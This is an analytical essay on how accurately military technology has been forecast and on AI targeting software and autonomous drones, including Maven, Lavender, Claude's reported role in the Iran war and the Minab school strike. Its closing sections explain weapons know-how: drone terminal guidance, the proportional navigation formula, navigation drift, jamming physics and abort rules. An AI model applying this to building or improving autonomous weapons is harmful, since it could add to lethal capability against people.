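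By the same reasoning, RAND expects little change in how armed forces divide authority. Under mission command, senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to reach them. RAND argues that AI will not replace this with either control by a single headquarters or swarms that decide everything for themselves, because headquarters and forward units will each know things the other doesn't, however capable their machines are. This argument holds only while the two cannot share everything they know, so it is strongest where the enemy is jamming communications.

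In cyber conflict, attackers currently have the advantage because they need to find only one flaw, while defenders must protect everything. RAND thinks AI could shift the balance towards defence by helping programmers write code with far fewer flaws. But an attacker who compromised an AI security monitor could gain access to the whole network. The benefit also depends on replacing old software, which is easy to overlook when analysing only the end state. This kind of analysis can show where a technology leads if its assumptions hold, but not when, and the transition may look quite different from the end state. RAND concludes that the advantage might go to whoever manages the transition best.

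### The 81 forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti, two leaders of the US Army Research Laboratory, made the most detailed check of military forecasts. They searched for predictions made between 1990 and 2000 about military technology in 2020, and chose five sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, O'Hanlon's book, the findings of an army project called Army After Next, and a novel by Ralph Peters, then an army intelligence officer. They drew 81 statements from these sources, mostly about ground warfare. They excluded nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, purely naval or air technology, and anything too vague to judge or too sensitive to assess from open sources.

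Ten senior civilian scientists in the US Army, all with doctorates and 20 to 30 years of experience, then scored the statements independently. Each scored only the statements within their own expertise, so each statement received between four and ten scores, for a total of 637. A forecast earned a full point if a complete system anywhere in the technologically developed world had passed its tests (technology readiness level 8), was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. Partly correct forecasts could earn a fraction of a point. Where the assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view instead of an average, and gave extra weight to the best-informed assessors and to clear published evidence.

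The mean score was 0.76, but it varied a good deal between categories, as shown below. The examples illustrate each category and did not necessarily receive its average score.

| Category | Example of a forecast for 2020 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and collecting information | Radar will see under jungle canopy | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | A drone will work as a jammer | 0.94 |
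| Command and control | Commanders will direct attacks by clicking on icons | 0.81 |
| Weapons against targets out of sight | Swarms of armed drones will destroy many ground targets | 0.75 |
| Protection | A system will defend a theatre of war against missiles | 0.67 |
| Platforms | A tank or gun will operate without a crew | 0.66 |
| Weapons against visible targets | An electromagnetic gun will work on an aircraft | 0.50 |

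When Kott and Perconti grouped the categories, the 38 forecasts about information technologies had an average score of 0.87, and the 43 about physical technologies had an average of 0.65. If a score of at least 0.5 counts as a success, 36 of the 38 informational forecasts succeeded, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones. Such a large gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance (P = 0.0044). The gap shrinks if a score of exactly 0.5 counts as a failure, but it remains statistically significant (P = 0.035). Both tests treat the forecasts as independent, which they are not. For example, many of the command forecasts are versions of one idea, a shared digital picture of the battlefield, so they tended to succeed or fail together.

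Albright found the same pattern in 2002 when he reviewed technology forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. He judged about 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communications to be correct, but fewer than half of the others. He suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its rising power and falling cost were already steady trends in 1967. This is mildly encouraging for forecasts of AI that advises or plans, but not for forecasts of autonomous weapons, because Kott and Perconti put the gun that finds its own target and fires in the category with the lowest score, weapons against visible targets.

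There are several reasons not to take 0.76 as the chance that a forecast about military AI will come true. Some of the 81 statements were easy to get right. One was that drones would serve as scouts, as they already had for American forces in the 1991 Gulf War, and another was that armies would use computers widely on the battlefield. Some other statements contradicted each other. Four of the nine forecasts about weapons against visible targets came from two sources that disagreed. One predicted that aircraft would carry lasers and electromagnetic guns and the other predicted that they would carry neither, so about half of the four were bound to fail.

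Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats. They changed statements that a technology might be available if research went well into statements that it would be available by 2020. This treats cautious and reckless forecasters alike, and makes it impossible to check whether events they called likely happened more often than events they called merely possible. O'Hanlon, who contributed to 33 of the statements, had discussed his uncertainties at length.

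The study does not count technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps its most profound limitation, because a country can suffer as badly from a weapon it failed to foresee as from one it wrongly expected. The limitation matters for AI in particular because several of the statements describe software that recognises targets or sorts through large numbers of images, but none describes a program that drafts a staff officer's memos, a task for which a large part of the Pentagon's workforce now uses AI.

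Finally, the assessors worked for the army, and Kott and Perconti ran one of its laboratories. Such people know the technology, but they also have an interest in showing that long-range forecasts are a good guide to research spending. The individual scores followed a fairly clear rule, so I worry more about Kott and Perconti's report that 89 percent of the forecasts pointed in valid and promising directions. That judgment depended partly on whether research in the area was still attracting investment, so the army can make a forecast look correct by continuing to fund the idea.

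### Why another study found 14 percent

Fye and colleagues, whose 2013 study Kott and Perconti summarise, found much lower success rates for technology forecasts in general. About 38 to 39 percent of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of those looking further ahead did. Taken at face value, the two results imply that military forecasts looking more than 20 years ahead succeeded five times as often as general forecasts looking more than ten years ahead.

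Part of the gap comes from differences in scoring. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within a margin of 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. A 1996 forecast that a certain weapon would exist in 2020 looks 24 years ahead, so the margin is about seven years, and the weapon must appear between roughly 2013 and 2027. If it appeared in 2005, the forecast would fail because it was too pessimistic, but Kott and Perconti would give it full marks, since the weapon existed by 2020. If it appeared in 2024, the forecast would succeed under Fye and colleagues' rule but would not get full marks from Kott and Perconti.

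Their rule is more generous overall to forecasts of things that were nearly ready when the forecaster wrote, and it also allows partial credit. But scoring is unlikely to explain the whole difference in accuracy. Fye and colleagues allowed a wider margin for longer forecasts, and accuracy still fell sharply after ten years. Fye and colleagues also covered a different mix of technologies and set aside forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers. We would need to score the same forecasts under both rules to tell how much of the difference is real.

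The two figures apply to different questions. The 0.76 is somewhat reassuring for a laboratory director who wants to know whether a line of research will produce something by 2045, but the 14 percent is more relevant to a general who needs to know whether the weapon will arrive in 2032 or 2042.

### O'Hanlon grades his own forecasts

O'Hanlon's 2018 paper *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* reviewed his 29 earlier ratings of expected technological progress. He had expected revolutionary progress in two technologies (computer hardware and software), high progress in eight, and moderate progress in 19. After the review, he kept 19 of the 29 ratings and changed ten.

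He kept both "revolutionary" ratings and 17 of the 19 "moderate" ones, and raised the other two, missiles and radar, to "high". He changed all eight of the original "high" ratings. He lowered seven, including chemical sensors, laser communications and nonlethal weapons, to "moderate", and raised the eighth, robotics, to "revolutionary".

On the revised grades, 24 of the 29 technologies made only moderate progress. Predicting "moderate" for every technology in 2000 would therefore have been right 24 times, compared with O'Hanlon's 19, but it would have missed all three revolutions, two of which O'Hanlon predicted. Any single accuracy score in this field has this problem, because most technologies change slowly and a forecaster can easily be right most of the time while missing the exceptions that planners mainly need to know about.

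O'Hanlon's grades also depend on what "revolutionary" means. Elsewhere he sets a stricter test, under which the new technology must also make old weapons and tactics obsolete. Drones had met the looser test by 2018, but he writes that they were still confined to important niches and had generally not displaced older systems. The "niche" description is now out of date, because drones carry out most strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine.

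O'Hanlon traces his two main mistakes to developments his method could not easily detect. He underrated robotics because he looked at technologies one by one, while the progress came from putting smaller computers, sensors and communications into many kinds of machine. The attacks of September 11, 2001 then gave the American military a strong reason to use armed drones, which could hunt for al-Qaida without risking a pilot. He also predicted that computers would improve, but not how vulnerable they would make the forces that relied on them. He thinks this vulnerability may have been the most consequential development of the period.

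For 2020 to 2040 he kept the 29 categories and added ten, among them AI with big data, offensive cyber operations and quantum computing. He expected change to be faster than in the previous 20 years, and perhaps revolutionary. The new categories cover technologies he had left out, but they help less with predicting how technologies will combine. The largest surprises from AI will probably come from such combinations, since AI is useful mostly as a part of something else.

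His self-assessment does not independently support Kott and Perconti's result. They took more statements from his book than from any other source, so the two assessments partly graded the same forecasts. He was also rating his own forecasts, and he calls those ratings subjective.

### Two official roadmaps

Armed forces also publish forecasts, usually as plans with stages. Unlike outside forecasters, they control some of the money, so they can affect whether a forecast comes true by buying what they predicted or changing their plans.

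The U.S. Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) extended to the service's centenary. In the first of its long-term stages, fiscal years 2015 to 2025, the Air Force would fully integrate unmanned aircraft, including into national airspace. The last stage, from 2025 to 2047, was a "path toward full autonomy". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the planners expected drones to replace crewed aircraft as the Air Force's dominant form of airpower. According to FlightGlobal's *US Air Force to outline unmanned air system doctrine to 2047*, they also wanted a new drone, the MQ-X, to work with F-22 and F-35 fighters against enemy air defences, and expected swarms to dominate the battlefield later.

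The plan lasted less than five years. In February 2014 the Air Force replaced it with the U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014), which looked ahead only to 2038. The MQ-X never entered service, but the idea of pairing drones with fighters survived in collaborative combat aircraft. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) draws on experience of flight-testing them. The planners had correctly predicted the job but not the aircraft that would do it, and the job was still being tested 17 years after the plan. An assessor who gave partial credit would score the plan quite well, even though a squadron commander who relied on it would not have received the aircraft it predicted.

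The final stage began in October 2024 by the plan's calendar, at the start of fiscal year 2025, but it is hard to check. An air force could be on a path towards full autonomy for 22 years without reaching it, and the prediction would still not be wrong. The prediction that drones will become dominant is clearer. It has not come true so far, though it still could by 2047. Even the more ambitious force in the recent war game included a new fighter, the F-47.

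The US Army published its robotics strategy in March 2017. C4ISRNET's *Robots are here to stay in the Army, says report* (2017) gives its three periods as 2017 to 2020, 2021 to 2030 and 2031 to 2040. The U.S. Army's *RAS Strategy* (2016), a draft from the previous September, shows how the planners chose these periods. They called the near-term goals "realistic", the mid-term goals "feasible" and the far-term goals "visionary". The labels reflected funding, as the army had partly funded the near-term goals, had submitted budget requests for the middle period, and had set aside only limited research funds for the far term.

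The draft strategy moves from modest tasks to difficult ones. By 2020 the army would buy more small scouting robots and invest in supply trucks that could follow a crewed lead vehicle. In the 2020s the convoys would become fully automatic, soldiers would get exoskeletons, and the first unmanned combat vehicles would appear. Those vehicles were scheduled later because driving off-road was the hardest technical problem. This sensible order makes the strategy more informative than a plain list of goals. Most of the near-term priorities, however, are to "increase", "improve" or "lighten" something by an unspecified amount, so an army could meet them by buying a few robots.

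A short scene set in 2025 is easier to test because it specifies a device, a user and a year. In it, squads fighting in a city have small scouting robots and a vehicle called the Squad Multipurpose Equipment Transport, which carries supplies, extra weapons and other robots. With this equipment, they no longer need the traditional six attackers for every defender. When the final strategy came out, Army News Service's *'Mad scientists' discuss emerging tech as Army releases strategy on robots* again gave 2025 as the year by which the army expected foot patrols to work with these transports. But the scene combines three predictions: that the vehicle would exist by 2025, that most squads would have one, and that they would then need fewer attackers. The earlier predictions could come true without the later ones.

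The strategy also predicted the order in which control would develop: robots on a cable, then remote control by radio, then partial autonomy, then full autonomy. The war in Ukraine did not follow that sequence. Jamming made radio control unreliable, and both sides responded partly by adding autonomy and partly by returning to the cable, flying drones that unroll a thin optical fibre behind them. The planners had put the cable first because it was the simplest arrangement, and did not allow for enemy jamming that would make it the best one.

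### Predicting use is harder than predicting technology

Kott and Perconti deliberately scored whether a technology was ready, not whether armies had adopted it. They argue that armed forces often wait to field something until a war makes it necessary, so counting weapons in service would partly measure politics. This is a fair way to judge a technology forecast, but readers can easily mistake the scores for a measure of adoption. Most of the assessors whose scores they reproduce gave full marks to the prediction that a tank, gun or mortar would operate without a crew, even though armies still put crews in nearly all their tanks.

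O'Hanlon explains why the second step is less predictable. Research takes years and produces publications along the way, so outsiders can anticipate some of it. How armed forces use the results depends on which wars they fight, who wins arguments within the bureaucracy, and whether officers find good uses for new equipment. His own errors about drones and computers came mostly from this second step.

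Forecasts of civilian adoption may be more accurate. Kott and Perconti cite TechCast, a long-running project that predicts when a technology will reach 30 percent adoption in industrialised countries. TechCast reported an average error of plus three to minus one years for its ten-year forecasts. Although this is a self-assessment, civilian adoption could plausibly be easier to foresee, because millions of separate customers tend to produce a smooth adoption curve, while a defence ministry can buy nothing for ten years and then order thousands of units.

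Forecasts that a weapon will be in use are less likely to come true than forecasts that it will be available, because a weapon has to work before armed forces can adopt it. Suppose that 87 percent of predicted information technologies become available on time, as in the 1990s forecasts, and that armed forces adopt half of those within the forecast period. About 44 percent of forecasts that they would be in use would then come true. The adoption rate of one half is illustrative, but any rate well below one would also make forecasts of use much less accurate than forecasts of availability.

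American experience in 2026 suggests that the delay between readiness and use varies greatly with the kind of AI. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, identifies eight bottlenecks to the rapid transformation the Pentagon wants, using autonomous drones as the case study. Drones need factories, trained crews and spare parts. Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field thousands of drones by August 2025, was in effect a forecast that all three would be ready on time. To use the language models on GenAI.mil, staff needed little more than an account and a computer they already had, so the models spread within months.

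## AI that finds targets and advises commanders

Advisory AI has spread faster than autonomous weapons, and some of it now helps armed forces decide what to bomb. Israel has used it in Gaza, and the United States in the 2026 war with Iran. Analysts expected such software to speed up targeting, require fewer staff and reduce mistakes in identifying targets. Experience so far supports the prediction about speed much better than the one about mistakes.

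### How a targeting system works

The software first collects data. Maven, the American platform, brings together satellite images, drone video, radar data and intelligence reports, so analysts don't have to compare them in separate programs.

The system then detects objects or scores people. To detect objects, a vision model marks part of an image and labels it, for example as a "vehicle", with an estimate of how likely the label is to be right. To score people, a program rates how closely somebody's contacts, phone use and movements resemble those of known fighters. The system flags anyone whose score passes a set threshold. A high threshold misses many real fighters, while a low one adds people who merely resemble them, perhaps because they live with a fighter or use his old phone. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides how many mistakes to accept across thousands of cases, before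 an officer has looked at any of them.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven can suggest targets, help staff rank them, and recommend the fuel and munitions for each strike. This reduces hours or days of work to minutes.

How people review the list depends on the kind of target. Planners choose a deliberate target, such as a naval base, in advance. Former military leaders told Albergotti that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of such targets compiled over decades, and that military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they normally ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. A missile launcher that appears during the fighting gets much less scrutiny, because it may soon move.

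*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July 2026 CNN report by Cohen, describes three stages of damage assessment after a strike. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to establish what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. The third stage matters most for judging the software, because a missile can destroy the building on the target list even if that building should never have been listed.

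### Maven from Somalia to Iran

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to recognise and classify targets in large amounts of battlefield data, according to the Belfer Center. Google worked on it first but pulled out in 2018 after protests, and Palantir took over. Maven was first used in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars that draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. AI was therefore helping American forces find targets more than eight years before the war with Iran.

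A strike in October 2019 shows the limits of detection. US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha, and most American sensors were trained on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. On this account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but that did not establish whether the people inside were hostile. If Maven had missed the vehicle too, the commander would not have had to decide whether to attack it.

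Shabibi also examined Somalia, where civilian harm rose after Maven arrived, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. This counts against the promise of more precise strikes, but it does not show that AI caused the rise, because the United States still classifies which strikes used Maven, and the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven was introduced.

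By 2026 Maven was central to American targeting. The Pentagon made it a "program of record" in March, a status meant to secure long-term funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven played a role in almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Senior officials said it identified high-priority targets and helped choose the weapons, according to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Less than two weeks into the war, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, publicly praised a "variety of advanced AI tools" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

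Maven's contribution to each strike is much less clear. Software can "support" a strike by proposing the target, recommending a bomb, or merely displaying information that planners already have, and the published totals do not distinguish between these.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Of Israel's two best-known systems, Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender rates people. *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) says that such tools let the Israeli army go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day.

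The figure comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, who gave it in a 2023 interview about a machine that the army had activated in its 2021 war with Hamas. He added that the army attacked about half of the targets. Taken literally, the increase is 730-fold, but AI is unlikely to explain all of it, because the figure compares an ordinary year with days of war, when an army collects far more intelligence and has more reason to look for targets.

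Most of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from unnamed officers. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers in *+972 Magazine*. They reported that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army had approved its wide use after checking a sample of several hundred people and finding the system right about 90 percent of the time. If the same rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male.

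The army denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. A database that combines sources and produces a rating could fit both the army's account and the officers', so the main dispute is over what the analysts did. Testimony from six officers with direct experience is serious evidence that some reviews were cursory, but it cannot establish how common this was. Sullivan points out that outsiders do not know how well the systems performed.

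The army has been more open about Gospel. In 2023 it said on its website that the system gives recommendations to a researcher, and that the goal is a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the person's identification. That goal is sensible if both are accurate, but researchers who approved every recommendation would also produce a complete match, so a high rate of agreement is not evidence of careful review.

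### Language models in the Pentagon

In mid-2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Sullivan treats these as parallel investments in competing platforms that led to GenAI.mil. People use that portal mostly for office work, so its large number of users is weak evidence of how much language models influence targeting.

Anthropic's model Claude became part of targeting through Maven. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Central Command used Claude during the strikes on Iran to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Hours before the strikes, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude because of a dispute with Anthropic, but removing it from the Pentagon's systems would have taken months.

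"Target identification" could mean several things. Albergotti says Claude scans and summarises documents for Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, however, relays earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

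The last figure is doubtful. It is close to the number of targets that American and Israeli forces struck that day, so somebody may have confused strikes with suggestions. Planners had also listed many of Iran's fixed military sites long before the war. The safest conclusion is that Claude processed information that people used when choosing targets. This role is more modest than picking targets but still important, because a summary that omits a crucial detail can mislead a planner as badly as a wrong recommendation.

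### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Between 170 and 264 pupils were present, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. There is no final death toll. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians were killed, including 120 children, while Cohen cites Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 adults. More than 120 House Democrats soon asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target.

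The best-supported explanation is that planners relied on outdated information. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation and had once been inside its perimeter. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which Air Force Times cites, shows that a wall separated the two between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website. The New York Times reported that a preliminary American inquiry traced the strike to coordinates based on old data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post story, reported that two more sources described the inquiry's findings similarly.

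Other reports suggest that people missed several chances to catch the mistake. According to The Decoder's summary of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen, partly because the military's systems did not exchange information. Cohen's unnamed sources add that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

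In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school itself was the intended point of impact, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission ruled out a stray missile and accidental damage from an attack on the compound. The Trump administration rejected the report, but the finding is consistent with the American accounts that the targeting data was outdated.

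Albergotti's sources blame people rather than AI for the strike, because analysts and officers compiled and reviewed the old target list. They think AI might have prevented it, since image-comparison software could have spotted the new wall and a simple internet search could have found the school. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI carried the faulty intelligence into decisions at unprecedented speed and reduced the opportunities to verify it, though AI may not have created that intelligence.

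Both views could be right, since old data could have caused the error and AI could have made it harder to catch. The evidence for the first is stronger because several news organisations reported that the data was old. To show the second, investigators would need evidence that, without Maven, reviewers would have had more time to check the target and would have used that time. Commanders who wanted to hit as many targets as possible on the first day might have rushed the review whatever software they had.

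Nine months after the strike, no official public finding establishes or rules out a role for AI. Central Command received an initial investigation report in April, but the findings were still unpublished in late November. Cohen's sources said that as of early July nobody had ordered the third stage of damage assessment, which would almost always follow a strike this important. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it.

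### Speed, staff and mistakes

The expectation that AI would speed up targeting has held up best. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or one about every 86 seconds. Officers could spend longer than that on each target, because many teams worked in parallel and planners had prepared some targets long before. If 40 officers each spent 12 hours reviewing 1,000 targets, they would have nearly half an hour for each, while five officers would have less than four minutes. The number of reviewers is not public. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time available for review is "exceedingly small", but he was not involved in the operation.

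Faster targeting has not won the war. O'Connor cites sources who say that by July Cooper was telling Washington his forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets. But Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Feldstein thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory.

The evidence on staffing is also encouraging, but it covers only part of the work. Emelia Probasco's 2024 study for CSET, *Building the Tech Coalition*, reported that about 20 people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. The corps developed its methods largely in exercises, where staff don't have to check whether a building has become a school. Albergotti describes thousands of people gathering intelligence and studying satellite photographs to build the target lists. Maven seems to save labour mainly in combining information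 and assigning weapons. The failure in Minab began with the upkeep of the target list, and cutting the staff who do that work could make matters worse.

No good public evidence supports the third expectation, that AI would reduce mistakes. The Belfer Center thought AI would plausibly reduce both misidentification and unintended harm to civilians. It pointed to systems designed to pause an attack when they detect passing civilians or the symbols on humanitarian sites. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. AI may therefore be able to reduce mistakes, but armed forces may not buy the systems that would do so. Even if the error rate fell, civilian deaths might not fall if the number of strikes rose faster than accuracy improved.

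### Automation bias

Most systems in this group keep a human in the loop, so their safety depends on whether that person notices the machine's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem the machine did not report.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated the second kind of error in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They had students perform a simulated flying task with gauges that were always correct. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right but sometimes failed to point out an event. When the aid missed an event that the gauges showed, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it.

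In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82 percent to about 46 percent.

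A third experiment is closer to military work. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it somewhat. Automation bias appeared among those with a little more knowledge, then levelled off as knowledge increased. Training may therefore reduce the bias, although a short course could conceivably increase it.

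None of these experiments tested officers approving real strikes. Officers have training that the students lacked, but they may also be tired, rushed and under pressure to produce targets. The bias is a plausible explanation for poor review, but it should not be the default explanation for every mistake. If Cohen's sources are right, commanders before the Minab strike bypassed warnings in their own databases, which is the opposite of deferring to a machine.

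Defenders of AI reply that human review was fast and faulty long before these systems existed. In 1988, about seven minutes after an Iranian airliner took off, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members told the captain it was descending towards them. Sullivan cites military research that attributed about half of all civilian-harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification and found that confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects, was a recurring problem. Lewis also found that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged.

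This reply shows that removing AI would not restore careful review, because much of the earlier review was not careful. It does not show that review with AI is as good as review without it. A second person who examines the evidence independently can catch many of the first person's errors, but a reviewer who starts from a machine's answer is less independent. Suppose a system makes ten mistakes in 100 recommendations. A reviewer who catches eight leaves two wrong targets, while one who catches only two, as the inexperienced radiologists' results would suggest, leaves eight. AI can also repeat one faulty assumption across thousands of cases, whereas analysts working separately will make at least some different mistakes.

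A fair test would give trained officers the same past cases, some with AI advice and some without, and the same time for each. The cases would need to include targets that later proved to be civilian, and some of the AI's advice would have to be wrong. Researchers could then vary the time limit to separate the effect of AI advice from that of haste.

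## Weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves

When software only recommends targets, a person can still reject a bad recommendation before anyone fires. An autonomous weapon removes that last check, so once it is active, its users depend on the limits they set beforehand on what it may attack, where and for how long. Commanders hope such weapons will let fewer people control more firepower, but in Ukraine the most pressing reason for building them has been radio jamming.

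### Why jamming favours autonomy

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by watching live video from its camera. The video and the pilot's commands both travel by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies so that the receiver can no longer pick out the signal.

A jammer near the target has a large advantage, because the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of the same power is 100 metres from it, the jammer is 100 times closer and its signal is 10,000 times as strong as the pilot's when it reaches the drone. The link is most likely to fail in the last seconds, when precise steering matters most. CSIS adds that terrain, distance and the curvature of the Earth can also cut the link, and that most drones then crash or drift off course.

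Armed forces can also respond to jamming or lost connections in ways that keep a pilot in control. Both sides in Ukraine use optical fibre, which enemies cannot jam, although the drone has to carry the spool. The Strategist, an Australian security commentary site, reports that after Russia lost access to the Starlink satellite service earlier in 2026, it relied more on mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay the signal to one another. With autonomy, a single drone can carry on without a cable or nearby drones, and developers can add the software to existing drone models. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukrainian firms building standalone software for navigation, target recognition and the final approach that works on many kinds of drone.

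### What a drone needs to finish an attack alone

The drone first has to recognise the target. It uses the same kind of vision model as a targeting system. The model has to run on a small processor that shares the drone's battery, so developers can't simply install the largest and most accurate model.

The drone must then track that object from frame to frame while both of them move, and steer towards it. Guided missiles commonly use a rule called proportional navigation. If the direction to an object stays constant while the distance shrinks, the two are going to collide, so the missile turns to cancel any change in direction:

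sideways acceleration = N × closing speed × rate at which the direction changes

N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. If a drone is closing at 30 metres per second, the direction to its target is changing by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) per second, and N is 3, the drone has to accelerate sideways at 9 metres per second squared, almost as fast as a falling object. The rule works the same way whatever the object is, so if the tracker jumps from a tank to the van beside it, the drone will hit the van just as accurately.

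Navigating without satellites gets harder the longer a drone flies. A drone can estimate its position by measuring its own acceleration, but small errors accumulate. A constant error of b metres per second squared makes the estimate wrong by ½bt² metres after t seconds. If b is 0.01, the estimate is off by half a metre after ten seconds and 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes. On longer flights the drone needs corrections, for instance from software that compares the camera's view with stored images of the ground. Fog, fresh snow and open water make that comparison difficult.

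Finally, someone has to write rules for when a drone should abort an attack and what it should do next. The drone may lose sight of the target, find an ambulance instead of a tank, or drift outside the permitted area. It then has to circle, turn back or dive into empty ground. Stricter rules stop more doubtful attacks but also waste more drones on false alarms. An enemy who learns which conditions make a drone abort can also fake them.

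### Guidance in the last seconds

In the simplest form of drone autonomy, a pilot finds the target and marks it on the screen, and the software flies the final stretch. The software does little navigation and follows only one object. The drone counts as semi-autonomous under American policy because a person selected the target.

This form has the best evidence from combat. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that drones with such guidance were three or four times as likely to hit their targets as remotely piloted ones. It calculated that putting the guidance on half of Ukraine's drones would increase their killing power at least twelvefold, but that does not follow if the total number of drones stays the same. Even if guided drones hit four times as often, a half-guided fleet would score 0.5 + (0.5 × 4) = 2.5 times as many hits as one without guidance. The three- or fourfold figure also needs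 care, since a count of only the drones that got close enough to lock on would leave out those that crashed on the way.

The same article put AI-guided drones at about 0.5 percent of Ukraine's drones. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, estimated that the Ukrainian military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million. No public count shows whether it succeeded. According to the military newsletter Trench Art, AI targeting spread widely on FPV drones from 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones from 2026, and it largely solved the jamming problem. But a pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press that the systems his unit had tested were "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles moving over uneven ground. Both accounts can be right, because the products vary and a parked truck is a much easier target than one bouncing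 across a field.

The largest figure for a single model is for the Hornet, a loitering munition (a drone with a warhead that can circle before it dives). A defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) said in September that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 of them in three months, or roughly 110 a day. The Hornet has a range of more than 200 kilometres, and its optical system can detect, track and attack targets autonomously. The Strategist credits the Hornet and similar drones with badly disrupting Russian supply lines. The 10,000 figure counts launches rather than hits, and it is unclear from the published description whether an operator usually confirms the target before the drone attacks.

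Russia's Lancet raises the same problem. Its operators traditionally choose a target on video, but newer versions seem able to lock on to an object and follow it. Russian units have published many videos of Lancet strikes but have little reason to publish misses, so the footage can't give a reliable hit rate. Footage of a locked target also doesn't show whether a person or the software chose it.

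### Searching an area

A drone that searches an area by itself has to select its targets from the objects it passes. Under the American definition, this makes it autonomous rather than semi-autonomous. The Harpy could do this decades ago because it looks for radars, which can be detected by their transmissions. Military trucks are harder to identify with a camera, because armies and farmers use similar trucks.

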